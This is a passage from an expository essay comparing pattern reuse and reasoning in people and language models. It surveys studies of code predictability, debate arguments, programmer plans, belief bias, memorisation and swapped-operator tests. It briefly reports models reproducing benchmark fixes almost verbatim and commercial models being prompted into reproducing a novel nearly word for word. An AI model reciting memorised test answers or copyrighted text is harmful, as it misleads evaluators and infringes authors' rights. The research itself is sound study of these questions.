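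*Natural Software Revisited* (Rahman, Palani and Rigby, 2019) measured the predictability of code again after removing the syntax. The detailed figures are in Rahman's master's thesis, *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code and its Application in Creating Parallel Corpora* (2018), which contains an earlier version of the paper. In a collection of 24 million Java tokens, separators such as brackets and semicolons made up 44%, keywords such as `if` 9%, and operators such as `+` and `<` 6%. A tool that suggests the next token would therefore often suggest punctuation. Without these three groups, Java needed about twice as many bits per token for all but the shortest contexts. English had needed nearly three times as many bits as Java, but this fell to about one and a half times as many after the removal of these groups and of very common words such as "the". English from Stack Overflow,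 a website where programmers answer each other's questions, was nearly as predictable as the code. The effect of removing syntax varied a lot between programming languages, and in Scala it added only about 11% to the bits at longer contexts.

Some code remained very repetitive. Rahman and colleagues found that calls to Java's standard library were significantly more predictable than English, because programmers open and close a file the same way in a bank's software as in a hospital's.

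In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2019) also removed keywords, operators and punctuation, along with English articles, pronouns and conjunctions. They then compared Java and English as parse trees, which spell out grammatical structure that can be ambiguous in an English sentence. In "They saw the building with a telescope", for example, either the people or the building may have the telescope, and a parse tree specifies which. Java was still more repetitive than English by both methods. This agrees with the direction of Rahman's result, although Rahman emphasizes how far the difference shrinks, while Casalnuovo and colleagues emphasize that it doesn't disappear.

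The repetition that syntax doesn't explain presumably comes from programmers' choices. Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest that people fall back on familiar forms when writing takes effort or a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. They found that legal English, technical English and the English of second-language learners are repetitive in much the same way as code, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. *Do People Prefer “Natural” code?* (2019) adds more direct evidence. Rewriting programs into alternative forms generally made their structure less common, and in an experiment, people's preferences matched a language model's scores. So some of the repetition in code is deliberate. Choosing the usual loop when unusual ones would also work makes code more predictable, but it also helps the next reader and doesn't mean the programmer was less thoughtful.

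### Stock arguments

People have listed recurring forms of argument since Aristotle, whose *Rhetoric* contains 28 of them. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues developed the modern catalogue of argument schemes, in which each scheme comes with critical questions that an opponent can use to test it. In an argument from expert opinion, for example, someone concludes that a claim is probably true because an expert in the relevant field asserts it. A road engineer says that a lower speed limit would reduce deaths in Milton, so it probably would. An opponent can ask whether the engineer is an expert, whether the subject falls within road engineering, what exactly the engineer said, whether the engineer is trustworthy, whether other experts agree and what evidence supports the opinion.

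The scheme and its questions are the same for every expert, so a writer could learn them as a template, but the answers differ each time. The argument gets weaker if the town council pays the engineer to defend its policy, and a writer can't learn from the template whether the council does.

Schemes describe how premises support a conclusion, but the content of arguments repeats too. Competitive debaters often have only minutes to prepare on a subject they know little about, so they keep a stock of general arguments. One is that banning a product creates a black market, which makes the product more dangerous and attracts criminals. In *Argument Invention from First Principles* (2019), Bilu, Gera and colleagues tried to write down such a stock. Annotators looked at 100 debate motions and drafted about 60 recurring themes, which two of the researchers reduced to 37. Each theme has two opposing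 claims. For clean energy, one is about the need to fight climate change and the other is about the cost to the economy.

To check that the themes applied beyond those 100 motions, the annotators tried them on 589 new ones, and 85% fitted at least one theme. Across all 689 motions, 87% did, with an average of nearly two themes each. The team also had people listen to 184 recorded speeches by debaters. The listeners found at least one claim from a matching theme in 87% of the speeches, but only 10% of the speeches contained such a claim explicitly. Some of the themes are very broad, and without the three most general ones, the share of speeches with a matching claim fell from 87% to 62%.

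A debater still has to know when a stock argument applies. The argument that a ban would create a black market works against a ban on pornography, but hardly against a ban on breastfeeding in public. Bilu and colleagues found that fairly simple programs could match many stock arguments to suitable motions, including one that used only the proposed action, such as "ban" or "subsidize". This supports the sceptics, because it means surface patterns can help choose an argument. However, a theme counted as a match if someone could plausibly raise it when debating the motion, which is a much lower standard than being a good argument.

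In *From Arguments to Key Points*, Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020) studied 7,000 short arguments that online workers had written on 28 controversial subjects, such as whether to ban homeschooling. A professional debater who hadn't seen the arguments had ten minutes per side to think of likely points, and then chose at most seven. Each argument went to eight annotators, and it counted as matching a point if at least 60% of them agreed. The debater's points covered 72.5% of the arguments. Another 22.8% were ambiguous, often because the annotators split between several points, and 4.7% clearly matched none.

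An expert can therefore predict most of what a crowd will say about a familiar controversy, although 135 of the expert's 378 points matched fewer than three arguments. Arguments that matched none of the points were not necessarily original. One opposed human cloning on the grounds that the world is already overpopulated. The unmatched arguments also had the lowest average quality rating, 0.75 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.84 for arguments that matched one point and 0.91 for those that matched several. People seem to prefer arguments that make familiar points, especially more than one. Since the writers had to be brief and the researchers had already removed the weakest arguments, the results may not apply to long essays, where writers spend most of their effort on evidence and replies to objections.

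### Why the average leaves the question open

All these studies measure how much of a text is routine. They do not show which parts decide whether it is correct. Suppose the owner of the rental flats from the first section gives a 10% discount for stays of a week or longer:

```python
def discount(nights):
    if nights >= 7:
        return 0.10
    return 0
```

Changing `>=` to `>` in the second line would change the function's result only for a stay of exactly seven nights. The function alone doesn't show which operator is right, because that depends on what the owner offered.

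The function has 15 tokens, not counting line breaks and indentation. Two models could both give a probability of 0.9 to each of the 14 tokens other than the operator. If one also gives the correct operator 0.9, its cross-entropy on the function is about 0.15 bits per token. If the other gives the correct operator only 0.1, because `>` was more common in such places in its training data, its cross-entropy is about 0.36 bits. Both scores are far below the 2 bits that Hindle and colleagues found for their most predictable Java projects, even though the second model would usually write the wrong operator.

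The measures of repetition can also miss small differences that matter. Gabel and Su also counted near matches, in which one token may differ. This raised the redundant share of C code at 20 tokens from 59.5% to 79.6%, but it would treat the two versions of the discount rule as the same. Rahman removed operators as well as semicolons from the Java code, so the comparison left out the token that matters most in this function. That was reasonable for a study of repetition, but it means that subtracting the repeated share of a program from 100% doesn't give the share that required thought.

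A single word can also determine whether an argument is valid. If "All towns that lowered their speed limits had fewer road deaths" and "Milton lowered its limit" are true, then Milton had fewer road deaths. If "All" is changed to "Only", the conclusion no longer follows, because some towns may have lowered their limits and seen no improvement. Both versions read equally well and make the same key point.

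### What programmers rely on

Soloway and Ehrlich (1984), in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, proposed that expert programmers rely on a store of "plans", general program fragments for common jobs. For example, a plan for keeping a running total starts at zero and adds each item in turn. Experts also know what Soloway and Ehrlich called rules of programming discourse, which are conventions for combining plans so that others can follow them. One such rule is that a variable's name should describe what it holds.

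If experts read by recognising plans, a program that breaks the conventions should slow them down or mislead them even when it works correctly, and Soloway and Ehrlich's two studies supported this. It is easy to see why from a small example with the comparison left out:

```python
largest = 1000000
for n in numbers:
    if n ___ largest:
        largest = n
```

The correct operator is `<`. The program starts from a million, so `>` would never change anything for ordinary lists of smaller numbers. With `<`, the loop finds the smallest number and stores it under a misleading name. That name and the shape of the loop suggest `>` because they match the usual program for finding the largest number, which starts from a very low value. An experienced reader who relies on that plan gets this wrong. A beginner who doesn't know the plan has no expectation to overcome, but also has less idea of how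 to begin.

The mistake resembles the one that McCoy and colleagues predicted for GPT-4, which did better with the common cipher shift of thirteen than with a shift of twelve. In both cases, familiarity makes an answer more likely even though the details rule it out. People make the mistake by relying on the name `largest`, which would be a reliable guide in almost every real program. Experts often use plans without being aware of it. When they have no ready-made procedure for a problem, they can combine what they know with more general methods, such as following the values through the loop one step at a time.

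Brain scans give some idea of what reading code involves. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) studied two brain networks. The language system responds when people read or hear sentences. The multiple demand system is active in many kinds of difficult task, including memory tests, mathematics and logic. Twenty-four adults read short programs in Python, and another 19 read programs in ScratchJr, a children's language that uses pictures instead of text. They had to predict what each program would do. They also solved the same kind of problems written in English, so the researchers could separate reading the code from doing the sum or other operation it described.

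Code strongly activated the multiple demand system on both sides of the brain, more so than the English versions did. The language system responded much less to code than to the English problems. Its response to Python was somewhat stronger than its response to made-up words, but its response to ScratchJr was not reliably stronger. Replacing the English variable names in half the Python programs with Japanese ones made no difference to the language system's response, even in people who knew no Japanese. Another scanning study, *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (2020), found that in fifteen programmers with at least five years' experience, the areas active during code reading overlapped with those for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, mathematics, but were distinct from the language network.

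So people do not seem to read code mainly with the brain system they use for sentences, even though code looks like text. This counts against treating programming as just another kind of fluent writing, at least in humans. Scans locate brain activity but do not identify the reader's method, so they are not evidence against Soloway and Ehrlich. The multiple demand system could be active whether someone recognises a stored plan or follows the values step by step. Ivanova and colleagues also studied people reading short programs, which leaves out most of what writing a long one involves.

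Learning to program may differ from reading code as an experienced programmer. Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues (2020), in *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, gave 36 people ten 45-minute lessons in Python and looked at which abilities predicted how well they learned. Reasoning ability and working memory together explained 34% of the differences in results, aptitude for learning foreign languages explained 17%, and skill with numbers only 2%. This is consistent with the brain scans, since general problem-solving ability mattered most, and a talent for languages could help beginners learn new words and rules even if experts don't rely much on the language system. With 36 learners, the exact percentages are uncertain, and a first course in Python is very different from designing software.

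### What people rely on when they argue

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. For example, "All trees need water. Oaks need water. Therefore oaks are trees" may seem valid because the conclusion is true. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, since cats also need water and aren't trees. Belief bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept bad arguments for believable conclusions and reject good arguments for unbelievable ones.

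In experiments published in 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard measured how much the believability of a conclusion affects whether people accept an argument. People accepted valid arguments 89% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 56% of the time when it was not. They accepted invalid arguments 71% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 10% of the time when it was not. Believability is a surface pattern, so these results show that people rely heavily on surface patterns when they judge arguments.

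People don't judge arguments only by whether they believe the conclusion, though. Among the arguments with unbelievable conclusions, they accepted valid ones more than five times as often as invalid ones. If they had judged only by belief, they would have accepted both equally often. Validity mattered much less when the conclusion was believable, perhaps because people saw no reason to look for a mistake.

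In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly to help people justify themselves, persuade others and judge what others say. Someone trying to persuade a listener gains little from looking for objections to their own case, and can start with a weak argument and improve it if the listener objects. The listener has good reason to be careful. The theory therefore predicts that people will be biased and lazy when they produce arguments and more demanding when they evaluate other people's.

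Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, including Mercier, tested this prediction in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants answered reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. Later the experimenters showed them answers and arguments that supposedly came from other people, though one was the participant's own. Of the participants who did not notice that it was theirs, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad. The result supports the theory's distinction between producing and evaluating arguments. The evolutionary part of the theory is much harder to test, and a critic can accept the experiment and still hold that solitary reasoning, for instance to plan a hunt, was also useful to our ancestors.

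A person's first argument is poor evidence of how well that person can reason. The participants who wrote a bad argument and then rejected it could tell that it was bad, but they hadn't checked it when they saw it as their own.

### Whether pattern and intelligence are opposites in people

"Pattern rather than intelligence" is a poor way to sort people or skills. Experts know more programming patterns than beginners, and good debaters have a larger stock of arguments than poor ones, but nobody concludes from this that the experts are less intelligent. Experts use the patterns to handle the routine parts, which leaves them more attention for the operator in the discount rule or the question of who pays the engineer. Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest that much of the repetition in code also helps its readers.

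The contrast is more useful for describing how someone handled a particular case. Two programmers might both expect `>` in the loop with the misleading name. One writes it and moves on, while the other notices the starting value of a million, works through the list 3, 8, 5 and changes the answer to `<`. Hanson's exam question separates students in the same way. The same person can do well on one such question and badly on the next, depending on how much they know, how tired they are and whether anything makes them suspicious. The belief-bias results look like a mixture of such good and bad answers.

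The two programmers differ in whether they apply a check when the familiar answer is wrong, and only the one who does has a correct program. A sceptic might say that the check, working through a list by hand, is also a pattern, one that programmers learn in their first course. An observer can test whether a programmer applies the check without settling that question.

These findings weaken two common arguments about language models. Good programmers also write code made of familiar pieces, so finding such pieces in a model's code does not show that the model lacks intelligence. The people in these studies relied on patterns but could sometimes notice when a pattern was wrong, so their reliance on patterns does not show that models are like people.

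## How much model-written code and text is copied

The simplest version of the claim is that models reproduce stored text, and it is also the easiest to check. An investigator needs the model's output, something to compare it with, and a rule for what counts as a match. The rule matters a great deal. Take this alternative to the booking function from the first section:

```python
def mean_price(stays):
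    paid = days = 0
    for s in stays:
        if not s["cancelled"]:
            paid += s["price"]
            days += s["nights"]
    return paid / days if days else None
```

This function also returns 60 euros for the same two bookings, and it always returns the same result as the original, but the two functions share hardly any wording.

An exact-match rule counts only identical passages as copies, so changing one character hides a copy. A looser rule slides a window of n tokens along both texts and counts the windows they share. With three-token windows, `avg = price / nights` has three windows, and two of them also occur in `rate = price / nights`, so the overlap is 67%. Longer windows rarely match by accident, but renaming one variable prevents a match in every window that includes it. A test of functional similarity runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results,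 regardless of wording. Two functions that differ only in that variable name would match completely. Such a match can't establish copying by itself, because any two correct programs for the same job behave alike.

### An early count

GitHub (2021) checked 453,780 Python suggestions that its coding assistant, Copilot, had made to nearly 300 employees. A program searched them for passages of at least 60 "words" that also occurred in Copilot's training data, and found 473. Each bracket or punctuation mark counted as a word, and an average line has ten words. An analyst then removed near-duplicates, long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and code that followed the usual way of doing something. This left 41 copied passages, or about one in 11,000 suggestions.

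All 41 passages that Copilot recited appeared in at least ten public files, and 35 of them appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot mostly recited near the top of a file, before the programmer had written much that was specific to the project. Two years later, GitHub (2023) reported that less than one percent of suggestions matched public code. But these suggestions were short completions inside a programmer's own code, which made the model more likely to write something new. A model that writes a whole program by itself starts without any surrounding code.

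### Whole programs from a specification

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on writing 186 whole programs. Each task comes from a real GitHub project, with a median length of about 7,400 lines. A software engineer, helped by a language model, wrote new tests of what the project does for its users, then a specification of the behaviour those tests check. A coding agent gets the specification, an empty folder and up to four hours, with no internet access. It solves the task only if its program passes every hidden test.

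The original projects are public, so the models may have seen them in training. To look for recall, Ding and colleagues cut the generated program and the original into overlapping 12-token windows and calculated the containment:

containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

Here G₁₂ is the collection of windows in the generated program, and R₁₂ is the collection in the original. A containment of 50% means that half of the generated windows also occur in the original. It doesn't mean the model reproduced half of the original, because the formula divides by the size of the generated program, and the models generally wrote much less code than the original contained.

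| Model | Tasks solved (pass@1) | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.77% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.38% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.35% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.49% | 24 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8% | 22.60% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 22.78% | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45.2% | 11.09% | 0 | 0 |
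| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.87% | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.52% | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.7% | 30.50% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.34% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 22.2% | 15.83% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 31.51% | 0 | 0 |

The solve rates are averages over four runs, while the containment figures come from one run per model.

Some of these models recall a lot of code. Claude Fable 5 shared more than half of its code with the original on 30 tasks, and nearly all of it on at least one. Since it was working offline, that code must have come from training. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost as many tasks as Fable 5 and never shared more than 14.35% of its code with the original. So a model can write most of these programs without reproducing the originals' text. Overlap also varies among models from the same company, since Claude Opus 4.6 had no task above 34%.

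If the three models with the most overlap succeeded through recall, they should do much better on the tasks where they copied. Ding and colleagues compared solve rates on tasks above 50% containment with those on the rest. Fable 5's solve rate was 0.6 percentage points lower on the high-overlap tasks, while Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. Opus 5's gap amounts to two or three extra successes in 25 tasks, which could easily be chance. Leaving those tasks out would lower its overall solve rate by only about one point.

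Copying part of a working program helps little because, at 60% containment, the model still has to supply the other 40%, and one mistake there is enough to fail a hidden test.

The comparison can't show that recall was useless, though. The projects a model remembers may be harder than the others, for example because they are larger or more intricate, and recall could have raised their solve rate from a low level to an ordinary one. Testing this would require training the same model with and without those projects. It is also hard to say whether the 14% overlap reflects recall or just what the task requires, since a specification fixes things like the names of public functions. It would help to know how much two people's programs overlap when they work from the same specification.

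### Copying what code does

Containment would miss cases where a model had learned a function's logic and wrote it in different words. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for such cases in four open models and five programming languages. Similar behaviour alone does not prove memorization, so they compared each target model with a reference model, usually an earlier version that had not yet trained on the functions being tested.

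Both models received the opening line of a training function, along with some of the code before it, and completed the function. A coding agent then ran the original and the two completions on about ten inputs. Meeus and colleagues counted a function as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

- The target model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Its wording was different enough that a standard text comparison would not flag it.
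- The reference model's version did not behave like the original.

One original function contained fixed values for particular cities that nobody could work out from the opening line. The target model, OLMo-3-32B, wrote a completely restructured function that gave the same results on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the language. In OLMo-3-32B, a text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the agent flagged for behaving like the original. About two thirds of the completions that closely matched the original's text did not behave like it.

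The Python functions that OLMo reproduced in new wording had an average of 83 near-duplicates in the training data with the same meaning but different text, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. The training data therefore usually contained the same logic in many forms, and the model seems to have learned what those forms had in common. A sceptic could fairly call this copying, since the content came from training even though the model did not reproduce stored text.

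The percentages don't measure how often this happens in everyday use. Meeus and colleagues chose functions with distinctive logic and prompted the models with the original openings, which makes recall more likely. Some of the matches may also reflect greater skill rather than memory, because the target models had trained on more code in general.

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, propose names for three ways a model might produce an answer. Recitation replays a stored passage almost word for word. Retrieval rebuilds a known method from memory, possibly in wording the model has never seen. Synthesis works out a solution from the problem. They studied retrieval by asking 15 models for well-known algorithms by name, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. The 599 problems covered 77 algorithms, seven programming languages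 and several input formats.

The average pass rate was only 41.2%, although programming sites and public repositories are full of these algorithms. Scores ranged from 12.9% to 88.0%. The models were small or medium-sized, so today's best models would presumably do much better. Pass rates for the same algorithm fell by more than ten percentage points when the network was given as a grid of numbers instead of a list of links. A model that had stored only finished programs would have trouble with this kind of change, but so would one that understood the method and made mistakes in adapting it.

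Maveli and colleagues also compared the programs that different models wrote for the same problem. None of the 2,625 pairs were identical, but in a separate comparison, 80% of pairs used the same underlying approach. They conclude that the models retrieve a shared method and write the code independently. The absence of identical pairs doesn't rule out copying, because two models could each recite a different published version. Only a search of the training data would settle whether they did. Maveli and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish retrieval from synthesis by output alone.

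### Changing the wording of a question

Many developers don't publish their training data, so researchers can't search it for copied output. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that doesn't need the data. It relies on the idea that a model may fail a slightly changed question if it memorized the answer to the original, but should do about as well if it understands the problem. The researchers gave eight open code models tasks from 19 benchmarks and altered the tasks step by step, either by paraphrasing the instructions or by giving more and more variables random names. They treat the largest drop in performance from one step to the next as a measure of "memorization advantage".

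Most models scored below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks. StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems, which makes sense because its training data included APPS. But its training data also included another benchmark, CodeContest, where its score did not stand out in the same way.

Researchers had long suspected that two other benchmarks had leaked into training data: Defects4J, a set of real Java bugs, and CVEFixes, a set of security repairs. Yet Defects4J scored only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other repair benchmarks, and CVEFixes scored below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the general kinds of bug involved. They also suggest that a model that has seen many copies of an example may tolerate small changes to it but be unable to handle a truly different one.

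High scores are also ambiguous, since a model that barely understands a problem may also fail when the wording changes. The method is best at flagging suspicious cases for closer study. Memorized benchmark answers are a real problem. Meeus and colleagues mention that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real bug fixes, after finding that leading models reproduced the fixes almost word for word.

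### Copied phrases and sentence templates in prose

For prose, researchers have mostly counted how many short word sequences in a model's text are new, meaning they don't appear in its training data. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that sequences of more than six words in the output of small models were almost always new, more often than in human text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) repeated the count with Pythia, a family of larger models with 334 billion tokens of public training data, and compared the results with scientific papers and Reddit posts written after that data was collected.

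In the largest Pythia model's text, 93% of ten-token sequences were new, compared with 98% in the human text, so the model repeated long sequences somewhat more often than people did. Many of the long repeated passages were software licences and other boilerplate. The model repeated two-token sequences slightly less often than people did, with 8% new compared with 5% in the human text.

The way software picks tokens also affects copying. When it always took the most probable token instead of sampling among likely ones, the share of new ten-token sequences fell to 69%. A model can also store much more text than it normally repeats. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that deliberate prompting got several commercial models to produce thousands of words of a famous novel nearly verbatim.

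Sentences can also repeat a grammatical pattern with different words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and searched for recurring sequences, which they call templates. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

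When models summarized film reviews, an average of 95% of their summaries contained at least one common six-word template, compared with 38% of human-written texts on the same films. Shaib and colleagues could search the training data of one model, OLMo, and found that 75% of its templates were among the most common sequences there, compared with 34% of other sequences chosen at random. This is good evidence that models pick up habits of phrasing from their training data and overuse them, but little evidence of whether the content of a summary is right.

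*QUDsim* (2025) found that models also reuse the overall structure of a text more than people do, for instance in obituaries of different people, and that different models often share the same structures. A reader who finds AI prose oddly familiar may well be noticing these repeated structures rather than copied sentences.

New wording is a poor sign of originality. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had professional writers judge expressions from human and AI fiction. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense and suited its context. About 91% of the expressions whose wording was rarest in the training data did not meet that standard. A quarter of the creative expressions had less unusual wording than average, including a human author's "Even when you're here, you're not here". In a follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the odds that a model's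 expression was creative were about half those for human writers, but each model wrote only five passages.

### Copied ideas and shared conventions

A low overlap score doesn't rule out copying. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding, used a coding agent to rewrite the library and released the new version under a more permissive licence. The original author objected. The maintainer replied that JPlag, a plagiarism detector, had found a similarity of at most 1.29%. But JPlag ignores names and layout and looks for long shared runs of syntax, so it can miss copying that changes the syntax.

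In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the full code of six Python projects and asked for a complete redesign. Of 54 rewrites, 42 had a similarity to the original below 25%, including six below 5%, so a low score doesn't show that an agent worked without the source. Scores also varied between identical runs. Three runs with Claude on the same project gave 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%.

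Unlike those agents, the models in *E2E-SWE* couldn't read the originals and could only draw on them from memory. But a model that remembers a project's design could restructure it in the same way, so GPT-5.6 Sol's low containment rules out copied text but doesn't show where its designs came from.

Ideas are even easier to reuse in an argument. A model could argue for a lower speed limit in Milton using only stock claims, without repeating any phrase from its training data. Human debaters also made stock claims in their own words in most of the speeches that Bilu and colleagues studied.

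Overlap can also arise without copying. For each of the six projects, a member of Moumoula's team independently wrote a program to do the same job. These programs used 54% of the originals' outside libraries, the same share as the agents' rewrites. They also contained 49.7% of the originals' distinctive names, settings and constants, compared with 44.5% for the rewrites. The figures are rough because there was only one independent program per project. Still, some overlap is unsurprising, since anyone who writes a face-swapping program will probably use the same few image libraries. Prose has similar conventions. In Shaib and colleagues' sample of medical evidence reviews, which follow a set form, 83% of the human-written texts and 88% of the models' contained a common template.

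## Programming tests with changed rules and unfamiliar languages

A rule-change test alters the rules or form of a familiar task so that the usual answer becomes wrong or unavailable. It is designed to show whether a model works through the logic of a problem or relies on how similar problems are usually solved, which a search for copied text can't show.

Suppose someone tells a model that `+` means subtraction in a small programming language, and then asks for the final value of `z` in this program:

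```text
x = 10
y = x + 3
z = y + 4
```

The correct answer is 3, because 10 − 3 is 7 and 7 − 4 is 3. A model that adds out of habit gets 17. One that follows the new rule on the second line but adds on the third gets 11, and one that does the reverse gets 9, so a wrong answer can show where the model went back to adding.

A model that has only learned to associate `+` with addition will answer 17. To get 3, a model has to apply the rule in the prompt while running the program line by line. A correct answer is evidence that the model can follow a new rule and recombine familiar skills, but not that it can invent a method, because subtraction and running a program are both familiar.

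A wrong answer is harder to interpret. The model may have misread the rule, lost track of a variable, or interpreted everything correctly but still added because `+` usually means addition. Two comparisons help distinguish these causes. If the model also fails under the ordinary rules, it can't run the program at all. A tester can also keep the same operation but replace `+` with a symbol the model has rarely seen, and define that symbol. If the model handles the new symbol but not the redefined `+`, it can follow definitions, and the usual meaning of `+` is causing the error.

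### Swapped operators and unfamiliar symbols

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made these comparisons with 11 models. They wrote a complete set of formal rules for a small language similar to C. One rule, for example, defines the result of a `+` between two numbers as their sum. The models received the rules with each program and had to predict the final values of its variables.

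The swapped version exchanged the meanings of paired operators: `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". The other altered version replaced the operators and keywords with letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script but kept their usual meanings. The researchers adapted the main set of 162 short programs, with a median of 19 lines, from coding exercises. They replaced the variable names with random strings so that a name like `largest` could not give away the answer or mislead the model.

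The table shows the percentage of these programs for which each model predicted the right final values.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B* | 77 | 2 | 48 |
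| Qwen2.5 32B* | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 14B* | 68 | 4 | 41 |
| GPT-4o-mini* | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 58 | 2 | 29 |

The models marked with an asterisk had no special training in written reasoning, and their scores here come from prompts that asked them to reason step by step.

QwQ 32B is the clearest case of learned meanings interfering with new rules. Its score fell from 98% to 7% when the operators changed meaning, but it still scored 86% with symbols it had hardly seen. It could therefore usually follow a definition when the symbol had no familiar meaning. It also scored 93% when it received no rules at all, so only the altered versions, not its high score under the usual meanings, can show whether it was using the rules.

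Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, lost only one percentage point under the swap. All 11 models came out in 2024 or 2025, so at least one language model could already override what it had learned about a symbol by then, though most of the models in this test could not.

Written reasoning raised the scores of the four models with an asterisk from 24–33% to 65–77% under the usual meanings, but it did not help with swapped operators, where their scores went from 4–6% to 2–4%. This would be expected if the models used the extra steps to run the program more carefully with the usual meanings.

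The models probably didn't score low because they misread the notation. In a preliminary test, they had to match each formal rule to one of five English descriptions. Most of them got nearly everything right, including with the swapped rules.

However, the scores also depended on how the rules were written. The results in the table are for small-step rules, which break a computation into the smallest possible operations. Thimmaiah and colleagues also wrote the rules in a notation called K, which describes the same language in larger steps. With the K rules, QwQ's score on the swapped programs rose from 7% to 71%. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B rose from 3% to 21%, but o3-mini fell from 63% to 41%. Because QwQ got most of the programs right when the same rules were written differently, its 7% is not a fixed measure of its tendency to fall back on familiar rules.

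### Where the best model failed

Thimmaiah and colleagues also used programs written by a fuzzer, a tool that produces random but valid programs, usually to test compilers. The programs had a median length of 794 lines and contained deeply nested loops and conditions. Under small-step rules, Gemini's accuracy was 69% with the usual meanings, 39% with swapped operators and 47% with unfamiliar symbols. Under the K rules, the corresponding figures were 69%, 26% and 49%.

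Habit explains only part of this drop. Unfamiliar symbols have no old meaning to interfere, yet they lowered Gemini's score by about 20 points in either notation. Swapping the operators lowered it by a further 8 points with the small-step rules and 23 with K. On these programs, much of the difficulty was keeping track of new definitions in very tangled code.

The number of steps does not seem to be the main problem. A third set consisted of competition programs that a model had translated into the small language. Their median length was 106 lines, and they ran for a median of 180 steps, compared with 190 for the random programs. Gemini still scored 87% on them when the operators were swapped. The random programs have many more lines, and a reader has to work out which branches run and which of many assignments still counts.

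When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked for a complete record of a run, including every rule applied and every intermediate value, the scores were much lower. Seven of the 11 models never produced a fully correct record, even for the short programs. Gemini did best, with 32% under the usual meanings and 35% with either alteration. But it had predicted the final values of almost all these programs correctly, so it may have reached them by a shorter route. For example, it could have turned each `+` into a `-` and then worked through the result as an ordinary program, as a person might. The test is also very strict, because one wrong rule anywhere in the record makes the whole answer wrong.

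In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this difficulty with a much simpler task. A model only had to decide whether a program would run or stop with an error, and name the broken rule if there was one. The researchers inserted one of five errors into the same valid programs: dividing by zero, calculating a remainder with zero as the divisor, using a variable before declaring it, placing a "break" command outside a loop, or placing a "continue" command outside a loop. In one example, they added a line that sets `n` to 0 shortly before another line divides by `n`.

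Swapping the meanings of `*` and `/` makes this task harder. When `n` is 0, `i / n` now multiplies and runs normally, while `i * n` divides by zero and stops the program. A model that looks for a division sign near a zero will get both wrong.

Marinov and colleagues tested open models built for coding or reasoning. The models still relied on what they had learned in training, did especially badly with altered rules, and got worse as programs became more complex. The low scores in the earlier study therefore don't come only from having to write long answers. The task still requires some tracking of a program's values, because a model can't spot a division by zero without working out the variable's value at that point.

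### Languages that hardly anyone uses

Asking for a program in a language the model has rarely seen also makes its habits useless. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) does this with five "esoteric" languages, which their inventors designed as jokes or puzzles. All five can in principle express any program that Python can.

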